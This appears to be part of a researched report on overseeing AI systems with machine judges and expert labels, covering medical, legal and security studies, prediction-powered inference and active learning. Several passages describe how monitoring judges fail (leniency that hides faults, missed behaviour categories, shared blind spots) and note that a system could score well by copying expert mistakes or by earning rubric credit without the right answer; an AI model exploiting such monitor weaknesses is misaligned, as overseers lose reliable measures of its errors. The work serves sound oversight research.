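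PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by doctors. It learns the standards of particular doctors, including their mistakes. In one test, GPT-5 was given only the first few words about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart. It suggested an overactive thyroid and two disorders of heart rhythm. The real cause was an abnormal connection between her gullet and the sac around her heart, which had formed after a heart procedure. PrecepTron gave the answer full marks, which Buckley and colleagues think may reflect lenient grading by the doctors whose scores it learned from.

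### Where judges and clinicians disagree

Two reviews cover the wider evidence in healthcare. One of them, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found 134 studies that used machine judges. Across 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Across ten that reported kappa, the median was 0.78.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found that machine judges' agreement with experts depended on the task, ranging from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Doctors also agree less with each other on complex tasks. On HealthBench, the machine grader's agreement with physicians was 0.57 to 0.71, and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.57 to 0.73. Both HealthBench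 ranges are macro F1 scores, which give "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is much more common. On MedHELM, another collection of medical tests, which used a different scale, the agreement of a jury of AI models with clinicians was 0.47, and clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43.

Many of the studies did little to validate their judges. Of the 49 studies in the second review, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three experts. Only 13 studies tested for bias, and none checked whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time. Researchers may also be more willing to publish results that show high agreement.

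Machine judges can agree well with experts overall but poorly on individual criteria. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five machine judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users with signs of psychosis, reports an overall kappa of 0.74 between a jury and clinicians, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

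Judges do best when they score something visible in the text, according to *Artificial Authority*, another review. Completeness is harder because the judge has to notice what is missing. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eyes, a judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely than a trainee did on accuracy (kappa of 0.79 versus 0.66) but less closely on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57). The weaker result on completeness is a bad sign for monitoring because omissions are among the errors users are least likely to notice.

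A machine judge can miss a whole category of behaviour. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether AI systems gave in to simulated emergency patients. A machine jury agreed with two clinicians on whether the systems gave in (kappa 0.94 to 0.96) about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other. But one clinician classed 5.3% of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other classed 10.5%, while the jury classed none that way.

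Leniency matters more to an overseer than random error because it hides faults. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four judges decide whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. GPT-5.5 passed 17 of 50 answers that this clinician would have failed. Requiring all four judges to approve an answer cut the number of such passes to eight or nine, about the same as the best single judge.

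Juries therefore help less than one might hope, because a majority vote will be lenient if most of the judges are. Williams and colleagues found that juries matched clinicians on only one more criterion than the best single judge, and the psychosis jury did no better than Gemini alone. By contrast, Li, Li and colleagues found juries near the top of the range for agreement. Their highest figure came from scoring multiple-choice questions based on guidelines, where standards can differ less.

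Judges can also share gaps in knowledge with the system they score, particularly if both come from the same model family. Buckley and colleagues found that the three leading models did not consistently favour their own answers. However, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that open models judging German clinical text preferred text written by models to text written by people.

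The German study also estimated that replacing a hospital's expert panel with a machine judge would change 57% of ratings and reverse 42% of choices between two texts. The judge would also miss 10% of the errors that clinicians considered major or critical, with a 95% range of 5% to 18%. More detailed instructions made most of the judges worse. The judge that caught the most failures also raised many false alarms, which experts would then have to check.

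Real cases may be harder than exam-style ones. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which more than 400 physicians rated AI answers on real patient cases across several centres. Their ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators given the same material. Physicians also disagree with each other, so the difference alone does not show whose ratings were right.

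Bokov and colleagues had similar trouble with their own judge, which scored AI-written second opinions from 0 to 3. They used physicians' ratings to tune a separate prompt for each criterion, and the average error on new cases fell from 0.86 points to 0.78. The judge did worst on the quality of the final conclusion, even though it could see the correct diagnosis. Its average error there was 1.67 points, including penalties for unusable replies, whereas always answering 1.5 would have given an error of at most 1.5.

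Most of these studies used models that newer ones now outperform. Better models may make fewer factual mistakes as judges, but they will not necessarily apply a particular hospital's standards. An overseer who switches to a new judge therefore needs to check that one too.

### Law, finance and security

In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experienced professionals chose between pairs of unlabelled pieces of work on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and financial analysts. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the professionals themselves and about 50% expected by chance.

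These figures combine many occupations, so a law firm cannot tell from them how well the grader handles legal work. Choosing the better of two memos is also a different task from noticing that both rely on an overruled case. To use the grader for monitoring, a firm would need to know what share of serious errors the grader misses in the firm's own kind of work.

The medical results suggest where machine judges might be useful in law and finance, though this is an inference. A machine judge should be better at checking whether a summary states the liability cap than at deciding whether the cap is acceptable for a particular client. In mortgage lending, it should be better at checking whether a file contains payslips than at deciding whether an unusual income is reliable.

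In law, a machine judge can also speed up the expert's work, mainly by making false alarms quick to check. If it quotes a clause to show that a summary omits the cap, a lawyer can check this in a minute or two. It saves little time in finding the errors it misses, because a lawyer may still have to read the whole contract when it reports no omissions.

Security teams can sometimes check a judge against facts instead of opinions. A tester can run an exploit to see whether a reported flaw is real, or give the judge known malware to see how much it misses. When Saul and colleagues tested detection rules and had Gemini decide the unclear cases, the combined system missed 3% to 7% of malware from known families. Dismissed alerts are harder to check, because the team may never learn whether an intruder was present.

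### When the system is better than the experts

If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the experts who label its outputs, the experts will be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree with it. Suppose a system answers 98% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions they will disagree on 68, and the expert will be wrong on 49 of these.

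An overseer who treats the expert as correct will therefore measure an error rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 2%. If developers halve the system's errors, the measured rate falls only to 5.9%. A perfect system would appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and a worse system that had learned to repeat the expert's mistakes could score better. At this level of accuracy, the labels mainly measure how closely the system resembles the expert. A judge trained on those labels would have the same problem.

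Some AI systems already do as well as the doctors who might label their work. PrecepTron reproduced a finding that GPT-4 performed as well as or better than doctors who used conventional resources. Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-5 could score at least 80% on some diagnostic cases after seeing 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) or fewer. In one of these cases, the patient had pernicious anaemia, and GPT-5 scored well without including it among its three suggested diagnoses because the rubric also gave credit for reasoning.

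One remedy is to have a senior specialist settle the disagreements between the system and the first expert. In the example, the specialist would review only 68 of the 1,000 cases and, if always right, would find 19 of the system's 20 errors. But experts and AI systems learn from many of the same sources. If the first expert also made half of the system's errors, the specialist would see only the other ten.

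Legal document review offers some evidence for using machine judges. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack compared manual review by lawyers with the work of teams using software, in an exercise where a senior lawyer ruled on disputed documents. The software teams found 77% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for the manual reviewers. Of the documents the software teams selected, 85% were relevant, compared with 32% of those the manual reviewers selected. If the manual reviewers' labels had been the standard, many of the software teams' correct choices would have counted as errors.

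In medicine, changing the panel clearly changes the labels, but it is harder to show that the new labels are more accurate. The senior ophthalmologist in the study of eye questions gave lower scores than the trainee on accuracy, completeness and empathy, which shows stricter standards but not necessarily better ones. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority on only 51%. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) compares two physicians with AI judges and treats neither side's judgements as correct by default.

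Experts could also use AI to help them label. Bokov and colleagues describe randomised trials in which AI improved doctors' decisions about diagnosis or treatment, though doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. In another trial, deliberately biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. These trials tested medical decisions, not labelling, but biased advice could also mislead experts when they label. An expert should record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice should come from a different model family than the system under review.

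Checking work can be easier than producing it, particularly if the expert can check one statement at a time. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study that split summaries of patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements and compared each with the medical record. The machine judge agreed with clinicians on 89% of the statements. A doctor who could not have written a better summary can still find a wrong dose by checking each statement, but this will not reveal an important fact that the summary leaves out.

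Later events can show that a system was right when the experts were wrong. If a biopsy confirms a diagnosis that every doctor on the panel rejected, the overseer can correct the label. Such checks are less useful for treatment, because the patient receives only one course of care, so nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Bokov and colleagues therefore checked diagnoses against the published ones in their 300 cases, but relied on physicians' ratings to judge treatment advice.

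## Correcting many machine judgements with a few expert labels

A machine judge that is often wrong can still help an overseer measure an error rate, as long as experts label a random sample of the outputs it scores. The overseer uses the sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is, then corrects the average for all the outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method as prediction-powered inference in 2023, and Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had published an equivalent one in 2018.

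Without correction, a judge's scores can put systems in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers systems that answer yes-or-no questions, are right wherever the judge is right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid. Each avoided mistake is a disagreement with the judge, so the judge's scores rank the systems in reverse order of accuracy.

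### How the correction works

Suppose a company's AI system writes 10,000 contract summaries in a quarter. A machine judge scores them all, and lawyers label a random 400 without seeing the scores.

| | The 400 labelled summaries | The other 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags as wrong | 48 (12.0%) | 1,018 (10.6%) |
| Lawyers find wrong | 22 (5.5%) | Unknown |

In the sample, the judge's figure is 12.0 − 5.5 = 6.5 points too high. Subtracting this from its figure for the other summaries gives 10.6 − 6.5 = 4.1%. In general, if J is the share the judge flags and E is the share the experts find wrong,

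estimate = J(rest) − [J(sample) − E(sample)]

The same sum can start from the lawyers' figure: 5.5 + (10.6 − 12.0) = 4.1%. The judge flagged a larger share of summaries in the sample (12.0%) than in the rest (10.6%). This suggests that the lawyers' sample happened to include slightly too many bad summaries, so the correction lowers their figure.

Here it moves too far, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. Suppose the lawyers found errors in 14 of the 48 flagged summaries (29%) and 8 of the 352 others (2.3%). Each extra flagged summary in the sample then means only about 0.27 extra errors. The tuned version of the method therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

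estimate = E(sample) + λ × [J(rest) − J(sample)]

The overseer ignores the judge if λ is 0 and uses the original method if λ is 1. With unlimited machine scores, the best λ for yes-or-no labels is the difference between the two error rates, which is 0.27 here. With 9,600 scores, the judge's average has some chance error too, so the overseer divides by 1 + 400/9,600 and gets 0.26. The estimate is then 5.5 + 0.26 × (10.6 − 12.0) = 5.1%.

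For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many random samples it would average out to the error rate experts would find if they checked every summary. The sample and the rest come from the same pool of summaries, so the judge flags the same share of both on average, however bad it is. The term in brackets then averages zero, leaving only the experts' figure. A judge that flagged summaries at random would add noise but no bias, and the best λ would be zero. A judge that mostly flagged good summaries would still be useful, with a negative λ.

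This guarantee depends on the sample being random and on the labels covering the same period and system version as the machine judgements. The judge's bias can vary widely from one system to another, as Dorner and colleagues point out, so an overseer who installs a new version has to measure the bias again. The method does not correct the experts' mistakes.

### How many labels the correction saves

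The saving depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts' labels from case to case. Let V(E) and V(J) be the variances of the experts' labels and the judge's scores, and let C be their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With n expert labels and a very large number of machine scores, the variance of the estimate is

[V(E) − 2λC + λ²V(J)] / n

This is smallest when λ = C / V(J). Substituting that value gives

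V(E) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ² = C² / [V(E) × V(J)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. With expert labels alone, the variance would be V(E)/n. The judge therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed for the same precision by a share ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) recommends this rule of thumb for planning studies. If ρ is 0.6, ρ² is 0.36, and the 457 labels needed to measure an error rate of 5% within 2 percentage points fall to 457 × 0.64, or about 292.

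| Correlation ρ | Share of labels saved | To measure a 5% rate within 2 points | To detect a rise from 5% to 8% (each period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 457 | 1,060 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 416 | 965 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 292 | 678 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 165 | 382 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 87 | 201 |

Because the correlation is squared, a mediocre judge saves very little expert labelling. The last column assumes the same correlation in both periods. The overseer needs new expert labels in each period. Without them, if the judge became stricter, the system would appear to have become worse.

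The method saves fewer expert labels when the judge scores fewer outputs. With n expert labels and N unlabelled outputs, the judge's scores reduce the variance by a fraction ρ² × N / (n + N). For ρ = 0.6, the overseer needs 297 labels if the judge scores 10,000 unlabelled outputs, but 333 if it scores only 1,000. This limits the method in small specialties, where experts could already label a large part of the output.

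### Why high agreement can save little

Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with experts, but that figure is a poor guide to how much expert labelling the judge saves. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and its judge correctly labels 92% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 outputs, the judge agrees with the experts on 874 right answers and 30 wrong ones, or about 90% of the total. But it also flags 76 right answers as wrong, so fewer than a third of its 106 flags are real errors.

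The covariance is the share of outputs that both judge and experts call wrong, minus the share expected by chance:

C = 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.106 = 0.0247

ρ² = 0.0247² / (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.106 × 0.894) = 0.136

The overseer still needs about 395 of the original 457 labels. Each label had a running cost of $43 in the earlier example with two doctors and an adjudicator. At that rate, the 62 labels saved are worth about $2,700, minus the cost of the machine scores.

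A judge that flagged 5% of outputs at random would agree with the experts just as often, like the two inattentive experts in the earlier example. Its average would be exactly right, but ρ² would be zero. The overseer could not use that average, because only expert labels could show that it was right. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any level of agreement from 50% up to just below 100%, there is an unbiased judge that saves no expert labels.

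It is more useful to know the share of errors the judge catches and the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. In the example, cutting false flags from 8% of good outputs to 2% would reduce the labels needed to about 300. Raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 95% would have almost the same effect (305 labels), but might be much harder.

False flags matter even more when the fault is rare. If a fault occurs in 1 in 1,000 outputs, a judge that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs will raise about 11 false flags for every correct one. To detect a doubling of the fault rate, the overseer would need about 20,800 labels in each period with the judge, compared with 23,500 without it.

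Noisy expert labels also limit the saving. If the true error rate is 5% and experts mislabel 5% of outputs at random, even a judge that was always right would have a ρ² of only 0.45 with their labels. Clearer guidelines for the experts can therefore increase the saving without any change to the judge.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that a machine judge no more accurate than the system it scores cannot cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The result holds no matter how many outputs the judge scores, and for any unbiased method of combining its yes-or-no scores with a random sample of expert labels.

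Let b be the share of outputs that are right and A the share on which the judge agrees with the experts. The theorem shows that if A is at least 50% and no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half. A separate theorem shows that when labels and scores are yes-or-no, no unbiased method has a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference, so switching to another unbiased method cannot get around the limit.

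The proof identifies the most useful judge that the assumptions allow. It expresses ρ² in terms of the judge's agreement with the experts, the gap between that agreement and the system's accuracy, and the share of wrong outputs the judge flags. It then uses calculus to find every combination of these that could maximise ρ². In the best case, the judge is exactly as accurate as the system and flags every wrong output, so its only mistakes are flagging some correct outputs as wrong.

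In 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 95% of the time, this judge would flag all 50 errors, along with 50 good outputs. An expert would still have to check which flags were correct, and ρ² would be 0.47. If the judge instead missed 25 errors and wrongly flagged 25 good outputs, ρ² would be 0.22. As the system improves, ρ² in the best case rises towards one half but never reaches it.

The limit is much tighter if the system is right wherever the judge is right. On yes-or-no questions, the judge then makes every mistake the system makes, so it cannot catch any of them. The judge saves at most one-ninth of the expert labels, and usually less. If the system is right 95% of the time and the judge 90%, the saving is about one label in 457.

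Judges can also give graded scores, such as a 70% chance that a summary is right. For these scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method. They adjust the scores so that, for example, outputs with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. They then define A as the average probability that the judge gives to the experts' verdict.

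For an output with an adjusted score s, that probability averages s² + (1 − s)², or 1 − 2s(1 − s), and the squared error of the score averages s(1 − s). The mean squared error over all outputs is therefore (1 − A)/2. For these adjusted scores, ρ² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the experts' labels:

ρ² = 1 − (1 − A) / [2b(1 − b)]

If A is at most b, then 1 − A is at least 1 − b, and ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), which is less than one half because b is below 1.

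A stronger judge can save more expert labels. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, experts must still supply at least ε/2 of the labels they would need without it. At best, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could cut 457 labels to about 115, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut them to about 23.

This is most likely when judging is much easier than doing the work, for example when the judge has an expert's reference answer or only needs to check whether a summary mentions a liability cap. It can also happen when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model checks a cheap one. But the better the system, the more accurate the judge has to be. If a hospital's system is right 95% of the time, the limit applies to a judge that agrees with experts on 83% of cases, the median in the review by Li, Li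 and colleagues.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by marking models against each judge's answers instead of the answer key. They calculated the largest possible reduction in expert labels from the correlation between these marks and the answer key's. The reduction reached half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It fell short even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the reduction with GPT-4 as judge was close to half for some models but always below it.

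Graded scores helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of single answers, it could reduce the number of labels needed to evaluate Llama 3 70B by slightly more than half, but the reduction for the stronger Claude 3.5 was still less than half. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are now well behind the best. The theorem does not depend on the models' age, because it concerns only how the judge compares with the system it evaluates.

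### Savings measured in 2026

Researchers often report the saving as an effective sample size, the number of expert labels that would give the same precision if used alone. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured it on 568 conversations between users and AI agents, each labelled safe or unsafe by experts. The three work for Emerton Data and wrote the paper to present their software for the method.

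They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It called 65.5% of the conversations unsafe, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its judgements had a correlation of about 0.59 with theirs. They then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and repeated this 1,000 times with different random samples. With tuned prediction-powered inference, the 100 labels and 468 machine scores gave an estimate as precise as about 143 expert labels would give alone. This rose to 157 when they applied the correction separately to each of five fields, such as finance and programming, and chose how many labels to take from each.

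The machine scores alone gave a much narrower range of uncertainty, but that range almost never included the true rate. An overseer who used only those scores would have been confident in an estimate that was off by about 13 points.

The saving was larger than it would be in most monitoring because half the conversations were unsafe. The published figures imply that the judge caught about 92% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged about 36% of safe ones. If only 5% of conversations were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, ρ² would fall from 0.35 to about 0.06, and the judge would save about 6% of the labels.

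Savings can be small even for automatic scores that rank systems well. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies the comparison of two translation systems, which resembles an overseer's choice between an old version and a new one. Its prediction-powered saving ratio is the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences for a pair of systems, averaged over all pairs. At a ratio of 0.4, people can rate about 40% fewer sentences and measure the difference just as precisely.

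On five sets of translations, the best automatic metric had a ratio of only 0.09 to 0.19. On one English-to-Chinese set, the best metric's average scores for whole systems correlated at 0.99 with people's, yet the saving was just 19%. The correlation was high because averaging over about a thousand sentences removed most of the metric's random mistakes, but the saving depends on scores for individual sentences, where those mistakes remain.

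Gao and colleagues also found that evaluators should usually rate both systems on the same sentences. Using different sentences for each system raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data. A hospital comparing two versions of a note-writing system could run both on the same consultations.

### When the sample is small

The usual margins of error for this method assume a reasonably large sample. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 expert labels, or 50 in each group if the overseer corrects groups separately. Below that, they use the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the labelled data to see how much the estimate varies.

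Fifty labels are too few when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no errors. The experts would then give all 50 the same label, so the labels' covariance with the judge's scores would be zero and the method would set λ to zero. The estimated error rate would be 0%, with a margin of error of zero, even if the judge had flagged hundreds of other outputs.

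Small samples can also cause false alarms. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with few expert labels and occasional extreme scores, the standard test for a difference between two systems exceeded its nominal 5% false-alarm rate, partly because the variances and covariance were poorly estimated. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the signs of the differences between the systems, was more reliable. But it detects fewer real differences and assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

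If the overseer uses the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error, the margin can come out too small and the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimate stays unbiased if λ is chosen independently of the labels. A monitoring programme could therefore take λ from last month's labels and use only this month's to estimate the error rate. Even if the old λ were 50% too high or too low, the overseer would keep three-quarters of the possible saving. If λ were more than twice the best value, using the judge would be worse than ignoring it.

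### Correcting by the judge's error rates

The main alternative models the judge's mistakes directly. Let T be the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags (its true positive rate) and F the share of right outputs that it flags (its false positive rate). If the true error rate is e, the judge flags a share T × e + F × (1 − e) of all outputs. Solving for e gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

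e = (share flagged − F) / (T − F)

If the judge flags 10.6% of outputs, catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 8% of good outputs, the outputs' error rate is (0.106 − 0.08) / (0.60 − 0.08) = 5%.

In practice, the overseer has to estimate T and F from expert labels. In the sample of 400 contract summaries, the judge flagged 14 of the 22 wrong summaries (63.6%) and 34 of the 378 right ones (9.0%). These rates are close to 60% and 8%, but with them the formula gives an error rate of 2.9%. Prediction-powered inference gave 5.1% from the same data.

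Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than even untuned prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen uses the expert labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the error rate directly. The table gives the number of expert labels needed to measure a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points, assuming unlimited machine scores.

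| Method | Judge catches 60% of errors, wrongly flags 8% of good outputs | Judge catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 457 | 457 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 395 | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 892 | 115 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2,910 | 129 |

With the weaker judge, two of the three correction methods need more expert labels than using expert labels alone would. The choice of method matters much less with the better judge. The smallest figures are optimistic, because 100 labels would include only about five errors.

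Knowing T and F is still useful when the overseer must decide whether a system meets a required standard. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, calculate the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the system had the highest acceptable error rate. They then subtract a margin for chance error in the judge's scores and in the estimates of T and F. The system passes only if the share the judge actually flags is below this threshold.

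At the 10% error limit, the weaker judge would flag 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 13.2% of outputs. If the overseer estimated T and F from 400 expert labels, 20 of which marked errors, and had 10,000 machine scores, the margin would be about 2.8 points. The system would then pass only if the judge flagged fewer than 10.4% of its outputs. A system with a true error rate of 5% would usually fail narrowly, because the judge would flag about 10.6%. The 400 expert labels alone, with an error rate of 5%, would easily have shown that the system met the 10% limit.

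Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test is more likely than one using expert labels alone to pass a system that meets the standard. The better judge meets this condition, but the weaker one falls far short of it. On collections of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, prediction-powered inference usually did better than their test. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method lets the overseer see whether a judge misses errors or raises too many false alarms. They also warn that an overseer who tries several judges or prompts should choose between them on separate labels, since the best score may be partly due to luck.

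If the overseer already knew T and F exactly, the correction would need no new expert labels. With the weaker judge and 10,000 machine scores, it would measure the error rate within about 1.2 points. But T and F can change when the cases or the system change. If the judge began flagging 9% of good outputs instead of 8%, and the overseer did not notice, a true error rate of 5% would appear as 6.8%.

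## Choosing which cases an expert should label

The estimates so far came from random samples, in which most cases are routine. An overseer who can afford 500 labels may want to choose more useful cases, but which ones are useful depends on what the labels are for. A security team that wants a better malware detector needs labels on the files that would improve it most. A company that wants every contract in an archive labelled correctly should send its lawyers the ones that software is likely to mislabel. An overseer who wants to know an error rate also needs labels on outputs that look fine, because some of them are wrong.

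### Teaching a model with fewer labels

In active learning, an algorithm picks the cases whose labels should improve a model most. The developer trains a first model on a small labelled set and runs it on a large pool of unlabelled cases. A selection rule picks a batch of perhaps 50 cases for experts to label, and the developer then retrains the model. This repeats until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

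The simplest rules pick the cases the model is least certain about. If a detector gives one file a 52% chance of being malware and another a 97% chance, the analyst gets the first file. Researchers measure uncertainty in several ways, such as entropy or the gap between the two most likely labels, but these measures all rank cases in the same order when there are only two possible labels.

Rules that pick the cases a model is least certain about can fill a whole batch with near-copies of one difficult case. CoreSet avoids this by repeatedly picking the case least like any already chosen. BADGE picks cases that would each change the model a lot, and in different ways.

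*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for choosing which programs to label, including random choice. The tests used 1.5 million Windows files from the EMBER collection, in monthly batches, and 137,500 Android apps from the ELSA collection, in quarterly batches. Each detector started with a fully labelled set, then retrained after every batch with labels for 1% to 10% of that batch. The table gives average F1 scores when the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs.

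| Labels for each new batch | Windows files (random forest) | Android apps (support vector machine) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 66.3 | 80.0 |
| 1%, random | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| 1%, most uncertain (entropy) | 68.3 | 80.9 |
| 1%, BADGE | 78.3 | 82.9 |
| 10%, random | 86.5 | 81.6 |
| 10%, most uncertain (entropy) | 90.4 | 85.5 |
| 10%, BADGE | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| All | 91.4 | 85.4 |

With 10% of the labels, the better selection rules came close to full labelling or slightly passed it. Selection mattered most for the Android apps, where BADGE with 1% of the labels beat random choice with 10%. On the Windows files, random choice with 10% of the labels gained 20 of the 25 points that full labelling added.

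With a labeling budget of 1%, choosing the most uncertain Windows files scored 8 points lower than choosing at random, and CoreSet did worse than not retraining. When there are so few labels, a selection rule can pick a batch of unusual files that makes the detector worse.

The team also tried retraining detectors on their own confident guesses, called pseudo-labels. Using pseudo-labels alone made detectors worse than not retraining them. Pseudo-labels helped when experts also labelled less than about 2% of each batch, but added little above that. In the paper's abstract, a cut in annotation of up to 90% is attributed to active learning and pseudo-labels combined, but active learning alone achieved this when experts labelled 10% of the data. The saving also excludes the starting set, which for Android was 75,000 labelled apps.

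Labelling ten per cent of cases can still be a lot of work. If the Windows files arrived evenly over two years, ten per cent would be about 6,250 files a month, which would take an analyst who handles 80 a day about 78 days. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store. At that volume, a company that reviewed 80 a day could label only 0.8% of them, and when the share is that small, a poor selection rule can do worse than random choice.

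A small labelling budget can achieve more if the training method suits it. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) send analysts the files least like those the detector has learned from. They also wait before storing new labels for later retraining, because malware labels can change. With a fifth of the earlier Windows files labelled, their detector scored 0.810 on later malware, against 0.795 for an older method that had all the labels. On Android apps it scored slightly lower than the older method, 0.855 against 0.879.

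### When random choice does as well

In medical imaging, the case for active learning depends on what researchers compare it with. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 models to outline organs, tumours and other structures in 3D scans. Experts outline small blocks of a scan, chosen either at random or by an active-learning rule. On four collections of scans, every active-learning rule beat plain random choice. But most of a scan is background, so plain random choice wastes labels on empty blocks. When the team centred some of the random blocks on a randomly chosen structure, no active-learning rule reliably did better.

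The entropy-based rule, which performed best overall, probably also chose the blocks that take longest to outline. A hospital that counted blocks instead of hours would therefore overestimate its saving.

A newer rule, from *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026), has done better. It splits two-thirds of the budget equally among the types of structure and adds some randomness, mostly to the early choices. In 24 settings, it was the only method that generally beat the improved random choice. It also worked on four more collections without further tuning.

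A selection rule may add little when the cases have already been filtered. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model had already cut the pool from about 278,000 comments to the 26,000 that concerned immigration. Within this smaller pool, none of four selection rules reliably beat random choice with up to 530 labels.

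To find out whether active learning would save labels on its own scans, a hospital would have to label both a chosen set and a random set and compare the results, which would use up the saving. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language software, found that uncertain savings were among the main obstacles to using active learning, as a similar survey had found more than 15 years earlier.

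### Finding documents for a lawsuit

In legal document review, each side may have to search a million documents or more. Lawyers call using software for this task technology-assisted review. One common method, continuous active learning, sends reviewers the documents most likely to be relevant instead of those the model is least sure about, because the aim is to find relevant documents, not only to train a model. The software learns from the reviewers' decisions, and they can stop when few of the documents it sends are relevant.

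Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, defend active learning, an older approach they helped to develop, against a generative AI tool. A law firm had tested both kinds of software on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and reported that the generative tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while an active-learning tool found only 64%. The firm measured both tools against one expert's labels on a random sample of 1,000 documents, 73 of which were labeled relevant.

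The two figures measure different things. A document found by the active-learning tool counted only if a junior reviewer also marked it relevant, while documents chosen by the generative tool did not need this check. The junior reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool subject to it could have scored much above 65%.

| | With junior reviewers' check | Without it |
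|---|---|---|
| Active-learning tool | 64% | 97% |
| Generative AI tool | 59.5% | 88% |

The 97% is less impressive given that reviewers had to read 34,409 documents, fewer than one in ten of which was relevant. Cormack and Grossman therefore tested a cheaper version, in which junior reviewers labelled a weighted sample of 2,000 documents. A model trained on those labels roughly matched the generative tool. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and training took eight seconds.

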